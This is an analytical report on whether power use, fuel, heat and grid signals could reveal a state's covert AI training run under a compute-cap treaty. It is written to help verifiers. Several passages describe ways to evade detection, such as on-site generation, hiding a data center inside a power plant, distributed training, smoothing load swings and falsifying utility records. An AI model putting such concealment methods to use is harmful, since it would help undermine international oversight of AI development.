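# Whether the power supply of a covert AI training run can escape detection

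## Covert training, open breakout and why electricity matters

In a covert training run, a party to an international agreement secretly trains an AI model using more computing power than the agreement allows. No such agreement exists yet, so there are no known cases. The idea comes from proposals for the United States, China and other states to agree to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. As in arms control, each side would need a way to find out whether the others were cheating. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, usually in a data center, and uses a great deal of electricity. Somebody has to generate that electricity, deliver it and remove the heat it turns into, and each of these steps could reveal the run.

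### What a compute cap would forbid

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the total computation used to train an AI model or on the computing power gathered in one place. Total computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The computing power of a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second or, more conveniently, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training.

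Operations are a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what people actually worry about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can predict them with confidence before training. Their paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty, the strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only four of the eight specify a number of operations: this treaty and the 2025 proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

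| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on clusters above | License or monitoring for runs above | License or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | none given | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
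| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, which matters a good deal for detecting a violation from its power use. At their rated speed, 1,000 H100 chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days; at half that speed, which is nearer to what real training achieves, they would take a little over three weeks and draw roughly 1.3 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^27 FLOP would keep 100,000 chips busy for nearly eight months at half speed, drawing roughly 130 MW.

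The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, sets a training threshold that some existing models already exceed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They set it low partly as a buffer, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. They use a historical estimate of a threefold reduction every year. If that pace held for four years, work that now takes 100,000 H100s would take about 1,200. For this reason, their draft also bans much research on AI algorithms, and any verdict on whether power monitoring works will eventually become outdated.

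The draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Although 16 chips could hardly threaten anyone, a limit this low makes it very slow to break the training limit on unmonitored hardware. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to report a run begins, and would take about two years to reach the outright ban at 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private people would exceed the cluster limit by accident. Each state has 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and list them in a register. After that, a verifier only has to show that a hall full of chips is missing from the register, not what the chips are computing.

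Some people would set the cap in units of electricity, so that power is the capped quantity and not just a clue to it. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers they build. The post admits that this measure is coarse.

As of early December 2026, no compute cap of any of these kinds is in force between states, and this year's talks between Presidents Trump and Xi have not produced one. The two discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), published before their September summit. At that summit they agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that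 humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. This is the nearest thing to a cap in recent public debate. He ranked it as harder to agree on than a ban on narrow dangerous uses or joint testing before release, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For now, any claim about how a cap would be broken is therefore a judgement about draft proposals.

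### Hiding a run, or not bothering to

A state that wants to exceed a cap can do it secretly or openly. In a covert run, the state exceeds the cap and tries to hide this from the other parties to the agreement. In an open breakout, it leaves or breaks the agreement without hiding it and trains as fast as possible.

Suppose a state owns 500,000 H100-equivalents when an agreement takes effect. In a covert run, it declares 400,000 of them and trains on the other 100,000 at an undeclared site, while foreign inspectors keep visiting the declared halls and finding everything in order. In an open breakout, it gives notice, sends the inspectors home and trains on all 500,000 chips in the buildings where they already are.

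The state that breaks out openly uses data halls that already have power lines and cooling, and the other parties know within hours what it is doing. They don't need electricity use as a clue, but they do need to know how much time they have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on sanctions, export controls and, ultimately, disruption. Gathering the chips in known places also helps against open breakout, because it makes them easier to watch and to strike. The state that trains covertly has to find power for a fifth of its chips at a secret site.

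It is fair to assume that such a state already has the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling may be too low, because knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, built from public sources, covered only 15% of the stock. An intelligence agency will know about many more sites. Still, the 100,000 chips in the example are only about half a percent of the total by number, and a state with a large fleet could plausibly leave that many off a list.

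### Why a verifier would look at power

Chips in storage give off nothing, need no special building, and are small for their value, so a warehouse holding 100,000 of them looks like any other. Once they run, they draw power day and night for as long as the training lasts. They do no mechanical work, so practically all of that power becomes heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to move out of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, the same as the electricity going in. A party hiding a run therefore has to hide both the power supply and the heat, and can't put off either until inspectors have left the country without stopping the training.

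Of the eight proposals compared, five include power monitoring and six include satellite surveillance. Most of the eight also include tracking new chips from the factory onward, which takes money and attention that a verifier could otherwise spend on power monitoring.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even very coarse information about a country's electricity use could help to expose undisclosed data centers, because a verifier can compare it with the country's list of declared sites and look for omissions. They also say that such data reveal very little about what the computers are doing. Even detailed readings from inside a data center cannot yet reliably distinguish one kind of work from another.

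Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are somewhat more hopeful in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They write that a verifier who can measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy can estimate the number of operations and judge whether the facility is larger than the agreement allows. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Such a comparison can cast doubt on a national total, but it doesn't identify a particular building. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

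The two accounts are compatible once we consider what the agreement forbids. Electricity use can suggest that a large computing site exists where the register shows none, and under a rule like the 16-chip limit, the existence of such a site is enough for a violation. If an agreement capped only the size of training runs and let states keep undeclared data centers, the same evidence would prove very little, because the owner could say that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions.

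### Who can read the traces

A powered site leaves four relevant kinds of trace: utility data, fuel purchases, permits, and overhead images. They differ mainly in who can see them.

| Trace | The utility | The host state | A foreign state | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility data: meter readings, contracts for connection | Holds them | Can demand them | Only by agreement or espionage | Rarely more than regional totals |
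| Fuel purchases: gas or diesel for generators on the site | Only if it also sells the fuel | Can demand the seller's records | Some imports; otherwise by agreement or espionage | Rarely |
| Permits: for construction, emissions, water | Only those that concern its own lines | Issues them | Where the host state publishes them; otherwise by agreement or espionage | Depends on the country |
| Images from above: buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Can buy them | Has or can buy them | Takes them without asking | Can buy them, in less detail |

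In arms-control treaties, "national technical means" are the methods a state can use to collect information about another state without asking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines them as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal imaging) and other remote-sensing capabilities. Several Cold War treaties, including SALT I and the INF Treaty, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, and a compute agreement could include the same clause.

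The literature is inconsistent on whether utility data count as national technical means. Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring, reasoning that a state can obtain grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten class power monitoring as something that needs the utility's cooperation, and list only satellites as a method a state can use entirely on its own. Aircraft see more than satellites but need access to the airspace. The stricter classification is safer for planning, because the meter belongs to the utility and an analyst who counts on reading it from abroad is assuming that an intelligence operation has already succeeded.

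It therefore matters who is hiding the run. A company that trains above the cap and hides it from its own government controls none of the four traces. The utility has the company's meter readings, the gas supplier has its invoices and the permit office has its applications, and the government can order all of them to hand over these records. The company might avoid the utility by generating its own power, but it would then need fuel and probably more permits. The draft treaty also requires each party to prevent prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and to report and halt any such run it discovers.

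A state hiding its own run is in a much better position. It can instruct the utility, the fuel supplier and the permit office, so it decides what outsiders learn from them. It can classify the records or give inspectors false ones. A company that breaks the cap with its government's approval has the same protection and belongs in the same class. Engineers, drivers and clerks may still talk, but a foreign verifier can't assume it will see the true meter readings.

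Harack and colleagues outline a partial remedy. The host state would submit declarations about its grid, the verifier would submit its own external estimates, and a secure computer that both sides trust would compare the two without showing either side the other's data. They see potential in this but also a serious difficulty, because a grid is a strategic asset. A verifier that chose its questions cleverly could learn more about the grid than the host intended, and the host could find out how much the verifier already knew.

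Overhead imagery is therefore the only one of the four traces that the host state cannot refuse to let others collect, though it has some influence over what there is to photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW when nobody is trying to hide them, but they note that this figure rests on a single piece of open research. They think nobody can fully rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively conceals it, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and consider the whole range very uncertain.

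## Estimating the electricity, fuel and heat to look for

Suppose an informant tells a verifier that a state has left 100,000 H100-equivalents off its register. To look for them using satellites or data from utilities and gas suppliers, the verifier first has to convert that number into megawatts, fuel and heat. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs gives the electrical load, and multiplying the load by 24 hours gives the energy used in a day. If the site makes its own power, the verifier can then use the efficiency of its generators to work out how much fuel they burn and how much heat they waste.

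The estimates cover three site sizes. A 10 MW site is about the smallest that satellites reliably find when nobody hides it. The 100,000 hidden chips would need 130 MW, and an open breakout with all 500,000 would need 650 MW. The fuel and generator figures apply only to a site that generates all its own power, from either gas or diesel.

| Electrical load | H100-equivalents at 1.3 kW each | Electricity per day | Gas per day | Or diesel per day | Heat from the computers | Extra heat from generators on the site |
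|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 240 megawatt-hours | 2.2 million cubic feet | about 2 tanker loads | 10 MW | about 18 MW |
| 130 MW | 100,000 | 3,120 megawatt-hours | 29 million cubic feet | 24 to 27 tanker loads | 130 MW | about 230 MW |
| 650 MW | 500,000 | 15,600 megawatt-hours | 143 million cubic feet | 120 to 133 tanker loads | 650 MW | about 1,160 MW |

### Why sources disagree about the power per chip

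Published figures for a single H100 range from about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts (kW), mostly because they count different equipment. The chip alone uses up to 700 watts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add about 575 watts for the processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server, for a total of about 1,275 watts. Switches, storage and other machines outside the servers add about a tenth, which brings the total to 1.4 kW. For 100,000 chips, that is 140 megawatts (MW), which Patel and Nishball round up to 150 MW.

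*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also gives 150 MW, but the number comes from Patel and Nishball, so it isn't a second measurement. At the low end, Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kW per chip. This looks like rounding, because the Nvidia server specifications they cite come to nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI also gets 1.3 kW from specifications for the same server, by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the other hardware.

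None of these figures includes cooling. Epoch AI estimates that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the power of the computing equipment when a data center runs at its peak. That raises 1.4 kW to almost 2 kW per H100, or close to 200 MW for the hidden fleet. But the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which lowers the average to 1.2–1.6 kW per H100. So 1.3 kW is a fair figure for a whole site over several weeks, though probably a little low for a run that keeps its chips busy.

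Figures from a real construction project fall in the same range. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned the power for a 150 MW data center. They calculated that it could hold 108,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kW for each chip with its share of the network and supporting servers. For every 2.7 MW of computing equipment, they allowed 300 kW for cooling and other machinery, which is only about 11%. Demand sometimes exceeded this allowance in summer. Cooling overhead thus varies a good deal with design and weather.

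Newer chips need less power for the same work. By Ardestani and colleagues' figures, enough Nvidia GB200 chips to match 100,000 H100s would draw only about 73 MW. A verifier who has an estimate of computing power but doesn't know which chips are used should therefore look for loads from roughly 75 to 160 MW, and use that whole range to estimate the fuel and heat.

### Fuel and heat at 130 MW

A load of 130 MW uses 3.12 million kilowatt-hours a day. To calculate how much fuel is burned to generate that electricity, an analyst needs the generator's heat rate, which is the fuel energy it uses per kilowatt-hour delivered. American statistics give heat rates in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. A more efficient generator has a lower heat rate.

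A heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour is a reasonable assumption when nobody knows what kind of generator is on the site. It lies between the 2024 US averages for gas engines (8,924) and simple gas turbines (10,999) in the US Energy Information Administration's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, average only 7,548.

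At 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the 130 MW site burns 29.6 billion Btu a day. That is 28.6 million cubic feet of gas, at the 1,036 Btu per cubic foot given in EIA's *Energy conversion calculators*. A combined-cycle plant would burn about 23 million cubic feet a day, and simple turbines about 33 million. These heat rates assume full load. Generators usually burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at partial load, which is how they would run at a site that keeps several units turning in case one fails.

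A gallon of diesel contains 137,381 Btu, according to the same EIA tables. At 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the site would need about 216,000 gallons a day. A typical road tanker carries 9,000 gallons, so this would take 24 loads a day, or one every hour. Real diesel generators would probably need slightly more fuel. EIA's 2024 average for engines that burn oil products is 10,512 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which raises the daily total to 239,000 gallons, or about 27 loads.

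The computers' own 130 MW of heat has to leave the building too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that liquid carries the heat from the chips to water, and outdoor equipment then releases it to the air. Some sites do this by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing all 130 MW this way would use around 4,600 tonnes of water a day. Other sites blow air over the coils of a chiller and use far less water, so low water use doesn't rule out a suspected site.

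Generators also give off heat. EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* calculates efficiency by dividing the 3,412 Btu in a kilowatt-hour of electricity by the heat rate, which is the fuel energy used to generate that kilowatt-hour. At a heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the efficiency is 36%, so generators delivering 130 MW of electricity burn fuel at a rate of about 362 MW. The other 232 MW escapes as heat, mainly through exhaust pipes and radiators. Depending on the type of gas generator, the waste heat could be anywhere from about 160 to 290 MW.

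When a site buys its power from the grid, this waste heat appears at power stations that may be hundreds of kilometers away. Generating power on site keeps the load off the utility's meter but releases the waste heat next to the computers, so the site gives off nearly three times as much heat in total.

### Lawful sites with the same load

The verifier also needs to know how many look-alike sites there are, meaning lawful sites whose power use or appearance resembles that of a hidden data center. Most of them are ordinary data centers. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The range for the larger sites is wide even though it is only a 70% confidence interval. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim thought this range was probably too low because it left out many data centers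 that companies run for themselves and many in China.

Newer counts suggest that they were right. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, identified 403 very large data centers in the United States, with a median capacity of 36 MW. That is already more than Pilz and Heim's lower figure for the whole world, and they estimate that their sample covers only 56–82% of the electricity used by American sites of this class. Worldwide, the largest cloud and internet companies ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. These companies hold only 48% of the world's data center capacity, so if most of their sites are similar in size to the American ones, the total number of data centers above 10 MW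 is probably now higher than 1,325.

These counts are based on capacity, but a meter measures actual use. In Guidi and colleagues' central estimate, a data center uses 58% of its capacity on average. A hidden site that draws a steady 10 MW would therefore use about as much electricity as an average lawful site with a capacity of 17 MW. Some of the smallest lawful sites use too little to be comparable, but most sites in the American sample would draw more than 10 MW even at 58% of capacity.

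Cryptocurrency mines are also halls full of computers that can run day and night. EIA identified 137 of them in the United States in 2024, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The mines average 75 MW and the largest reach 500 MW, so even a training run well above the 10 MW level could resemble a mine. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses, but don't count them. Many of these users have a flat load, meaning their electricity use hardly changes between day and night. An aluminum smelter, for example, needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, so one that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 MW around the clock.

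Below 10 MW, where a run could still break the strictest proposed cap, the number of other sites with similar loads grows quickly. At about 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten's examples include large hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, they count millions of American businesses with comparable loads.

Epoch AI now lists 96 large AI data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, or about 200 MW each on average. A hidden load of 130 MW would be unremarkable among them, but one of 650 MW would have few equals. Epoch AI's estimates put the computing equipment above 650 MW at three of these sites and at 636 MW at a fourth. Outside AI, mainly the largest factories draw that much power.

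Loads in the middle of the scale are becoming more common, however. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of this year. Companies won't build all of them, but a load of 130 MW will attract less attention in a few years than it does now.

Location matters as much as size. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) reports that twenty regional markets hold 60% of the largest operators' capacity, and that Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together hold 17%. A new 10 MW load would be one among many near Beijing but conspicuous in a province with little industry and no other data centers. A verifier should therefore count look-alikes by region rather than rely on a world total.

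Public records rarely show whether a data center is used for AI. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) used almost 15,000 web pages to compile an inventory of 9,946 data centers worldwide, and found site-level public evidence of AI use at only 181. They rightly don't conclude that the others do no AI work, and leave most of them unresolved. They also trained a statistical model on features such as power capacity, rack density and cooling, but they describe it as a way to find likelier candidates, not to confirm AI use. Public evidence was this scarce even though most of the owners had no treaty to evade and no particular reason to hide their work.

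A treaty register would shorten the list of suspect sites, because the verifier could cross off every declared AI site. Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories would remain, since they would have no AI chips to declare. If 1,500 such sites were left, a test that wrongly flagged only one in twenty would still mix perhaps one covert site with 75 innocent ones.

These estimates assume that the hidden fleet is in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. At 1.3 kW per chip, each site would draw about 6.5 MW, and the verifier would have to look among loads of a much more common size. Partly for this reason, they prefer to track the chips themselves.

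A load of 6.5 or 10 MW is substantial, and if it comes from the grid, the utility measures and bills it. A small run is hard to find mainly because thousands of lawful customers get similar bills.

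## Looking for the load on the public grid

The public grid is the most convenient source of power for a data center, but using it involves many outsiders. Before a site can draw 130 MW, engineers at the utility have to study the request, build a line and a substation, and install transformers. Afterwards they read the meter and balance supply and demand from second to second. All of this work leaves records, though a 10 MW site needs much less of it and so leaves fewer.

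### From the connection request to the control room

Interconnection, the process of joining a large user to the grid, starts with an application that gives the site's location, its maximum load and the date it needs power. Utility planners add the new load to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line would overload or the voltage would sag, including when a nearby line or power station fails.

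For 130 MW, the study usually leads to construction. A local distribution line, the kind that runs along a street, typically carries around 10 MW. Delivering 130 MW at 13.8 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for such lines, would take more than 5,400 amperes, compared with about 330 at 230 kV. A user of this size therefore connects to the high-voltage network through its own substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. A 10 MW user can often manage with one or two local lines from an existing substation.

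| Stage | Record of a 130 MW user | Record of a 10 MW user |
|---|---|---|
| Request and study | Application and a study of the high-voltage network | Application and often only a short study of local lines |
| Line and substation | High-voltage line and a separate substation, both visible from above | Usually a local line from an existing substation |
| Transformers | Two or more very large units with long delivery times | Smaller units that many other customers also buy |
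| Meter | About 94,000 megawatt-hours a month | About 7,200 megawatt-hours a month |
| Control room | A separate item in the operator's displays and forecasts | Part of a substation's total |

Some of these records can be years older than the training run. At a February conference of NERC (2026), which writes reliability rules for North American grids, Patrick Gravois of the Texas grid operator ERCOT reported that ERCOT had approved connection studies for large users totaling 22,909 MW. Only 5,728 MW of this was operating, so ERCOT knew of the other three-quarters before it went into operation.

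In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years for a connection. Large transformers ordered in 2025 commonly took two to three years to arrive. Supply has not caught up since, and shortages of equipment and skilled labor threaten even projects that big technology companies support, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026).

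A government can put its own site at the front of the queue and give it transformers meant for another customer, so we can't infer from these waits how early a state would have to start. The other customer's project will then be late, and its owner may complain. The application attracts little attention where many companies are applying. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that Dominion had contracts for 40,000 MW of data center power in December 2024. That is enough for about 300 sites of 130 MW.

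Once the site is running, the grid operator's control room receives readings every few seconds. The utility Dominion knows its data center load in some detail. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides its engineers published with Wharton (2026), gives the maximum load of the Loudoun County cluster as 4,247.6 MW.

### Comparing generation with metered use

A grid stores very little energy, so over a month, generation plus imports must equal metered use plus exports plus losses. Most of the losses are heat from lines and transformers, but they also include theft and errors from faulty meters, because the utility counts any electricity it can't otherwise account for as a loss.

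If a region's power stations generate 5,000 MW on average, with no imports or exports and losses of 5%, its meters record 4,750 MW, which is 250 MW less than the stations generate. If a hidden user then draws power without adding to the metered total, the stations have to generate more.

| Hidden user | Generation | Metered use | Missing power | Apparent losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 MW | 4,750 MW | 250 MW | 5.0% |
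| 10 MW | 5,010 MW | 4,750 MW | 260 MW | 5.2% |
| 130 MW | 5,130 MW | 4,750 MW | 380 MW | 7.4% |

Losses change with the weather and with how heavily people use the lines. Suppose they normally vary between 4.5% and 5.5% from month to month, about 25 MW either way. The 10 MW user adds 0.2% to the load, which is too small to stand out from this variation. The 130 MW user adds 2.6%, about five times the normal variation, and the utility would want to know why. Utilities look for illegal cryptocurrency mines in the same way.

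The result depends heavily on the size of the region. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, had a load of almost 100,000 MW on the July morning that Wharton describes, and 130 MW would be 0.13% of that. China uses more than 1,100,000 MW on average, so 130 MW is about 0.01% of its national total. National statistics, which are the easiest for a foreign state to obtain, are therefore useless here. Data for single substations would be far better, because even a hidden load of 10 MW is 5% of the total at a substation that serves 200 MW.

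The comparison can also miss a hidden site in two ways. First, if the site has a working meter but is billed as a factory, its 130 MW appears on both sides of the balance and the apparent losses stay at 5%. The verifier then has to check whether the factory needs that much power. Second, the site may be inside a power plant. Wasil and colleagues list this among the ways to evade energy monitoring, because the data center's electricity may never reach the public grid. A verifier should therefore start from the total output of the generators, or from their fuel, rather than from what the plant delivers to the grid.

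A verifier without customer data can still look for a sudden rise in the region's total load. The best time to look is on mild nights, when people use little heating or air conditioning. If the load in the example falls to 3,500 MW on such a night, 130 MW is 3.7% of it. The verifier would first have to rule out new lawful users, which is becoming harder. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports NERC's finding that delays in connecting data centers complicate demand forecasts.

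### What the shape of the load reveals

A data center's load stays flat from hour to hour. That sets it apart from most offices and shops, which use much more power by day, but not from the other look-alike sites.

A training run's power use can look very different when measured second by second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using data from real training jobs at Microsoft. Training repeats a short cycle. Each chip first works on its own share of the data, drawing nearly its maximum power. Then all the chips exchange their results, and many sit almost idle until the exchange is finished. Depending on the job, the cycle takes from less than a second to tens of seconds. Because thousands of chips pause together, the power use of the whole building rises and falls with them.

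*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a power swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s. The calculation assumes that each chip drops from 700 watts to about 100 and that the power supplies lose a tenth of what they draw, so the load on the grid falls by 667 watts per chip. A 130 MW site could thus fall to about 63 MW and return to full power within seconds. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes every chip pauses at the same moment and nothing smooths the swing.

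An ordinary billing meter misses these swings because it averages over 15 minutes or more. Utilities can record them with synchrophasors, instruments that measure voltage and current many times a second and precisely timestamp each reading. Dominion recorded an AI training site this way for more than a year. The data showed a cycle about every 2.5 seconds, or 0.40 hertz (Hz), which engineers first mistook for a grid stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

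The same kind of data may show when the work changes. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra and Delaree, 2026) reports that the pattern of a training load changes abruptly every few days, and presents a method for detecting these changes. Some patterns return later, perhaps because the owner reuses a training setup. An operator could use this method to estimate when one stage of a run ended and another began, but not to tell what model the owner was training.

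Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' questions, does not produce similar swings. This is more encouraging for detection than Harack and colleagues' doubts about telling one kind of work from another, though both may be right. Regular swings of tens of megawatts at an undeclared site would be strong evidence of training, because few other electricity users produce similar ones. The power use of electric arc furnaces in steelworks swings just as widely, but irregularly.

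The absence of swings proves very little, because lawful operators also remove them. Swings can damage turbines and make the grid unstable, so utilities limit them, typically at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz. Choukse and colleagues tested software, chip settings and energy storage as ways to meet such limits. Ardestani and colleagues describe smoothing software on one of Meta's large training clusters. As smoothing becomes normal practice, fewer training sites will show swings, and a smooth load won't be suspicious.

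Data centers have other electrical signatures that don't depend on training. The electronics in their power supplies and backup batteries can distort the smooth wave of the grid's current. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that Dominion saw coming from an area with many data centers for about two hours. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. The review also mentions research on flickering voltage and on distortion at frequencies too high for synchrophasors to measure. These effects could help tell a data center from a smelter or a hospital, but an ordinary data center produces them too.

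Short circuits on the grid offer another way to test whether a load is a data center. On July 10, 2024, six faults in Northern Virginia, each lasting less than a tenth of a second, made the voltage dip repeatedly. About 1,500 MW of load disappeared from the grid as 60 data centers switched to backup power. According to Power Magazine, NERC's investigators concluded that all of the lost load was data center load and that the customers' own equipment had disconnected it. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Many of the backup systems did not return to the grid automatically after repeated faults, so staff had to switch them back by hand.

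Few factories would behave like this. If a supposed paper mill dropped off the grid at the third dip together with the data centers around it, the grid operator would have good reason to visit. But the test only works if a fault happens nearby and someone compares individual customers' records afterwards.

### Reading the grid from a distance

Some of these signals travel a long way. On July 22, 2026, another fault in Northern Virginia knocked about 3,800 MW of data center load off the grid, the largest such loss in PJM's history. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million electrical sensors at customers' premises, reports that sensors thousands of miles away recorded the change in frequency. The large changes in voltage stayed mostly in Virginia and Maryland.

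Frequency reflects the balance between total generation and demand on a connected grid. When load disappears, the generators briefly produce too much power and speed up, so the frequency rises everywhere. Voltage depends much more on local conditions. A distant sensor can therefore detect a disturbance, but locating it requires sensors nearby.

The July event was also about 30 times as large as the hidden site in the example. PJM recorded a peak of 60.092 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz. If the effect is proportional to the load, a site that suddenly dropped 130 MW would raise the frequency by only about 0.003 Hz, which is less than the grid's ordinary random variation. A steady load leaves no lasting trace in the frequency, because generators adjust their output to match it.

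Regular swings are easier to find, since a sensor can add up thousands of cycles until the pattern stands out from the noise. They can also spread over long distances. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW that sensors as far away as New England picked up. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) found in simulations that training loads could set off similar oscillations across a wide area. This happens most readily when the training cycle matches a natural frequency of the grid.

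A foreign state could watch for such a pattern with a sensor plugged into a wall socket at its embassy or in a neighboring country on the same grid. Tracing the pattern to a particular building is much harder. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that methods exist for locating the source of an oscillation, but they generally work best with measurements from many points on the grid, and the operator owns most of the instruments that take them. Declared training sites on the same grid would also produce similar patterns. Distant readings might therefore occasionally raise suspicion, but only the operator can routinely connect a signal to a customer.

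### When the state controls the utility

All of this assumes that the utility's records are honest. If the state itself is hiding the run, the verifier may receive falsified records that appear to account for all the power. This is the main objection to relying on grid data, and it is a serious one for a treaty between rival states.

Analysts can in principle catch false figures by checking them against three things the state doesn't fully control: the fuel that power stations burn, the lines that satellites can photograph, and the records of neighboring grids. American analysts used such clues in the Cold War to reconstruct the power supply of Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals. But the three checks differ a good deal in how much they can show about a 130 MW load.

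Fuel use is a weak check at this scale. If the region in the example ran entirely on efficient gas plants, it would burn about 870 million cubic feet a day, and the hidden site would account for about 23 million of that. The verifier would have to know the region's fuel use to within 2% or so. That may be possible if the gas arrives through a foreign pipeline with a meter on the exporter's side. Estimates based on satellite images of coal piles or smoke are unlikely to be accurate enough. The check can't be used in a region that runs on hydropower, because it burns no fuel.

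Operators of neighboring grids can confirm only the power that crosses the border. During the July 2026 event, PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute, and its neighbors could read the same change on their own meters. A state therefore can't easily lie about its imports and exports. But it can generate the extra 130 MW domestically, and in a large country most neighboring regions are under the same government.

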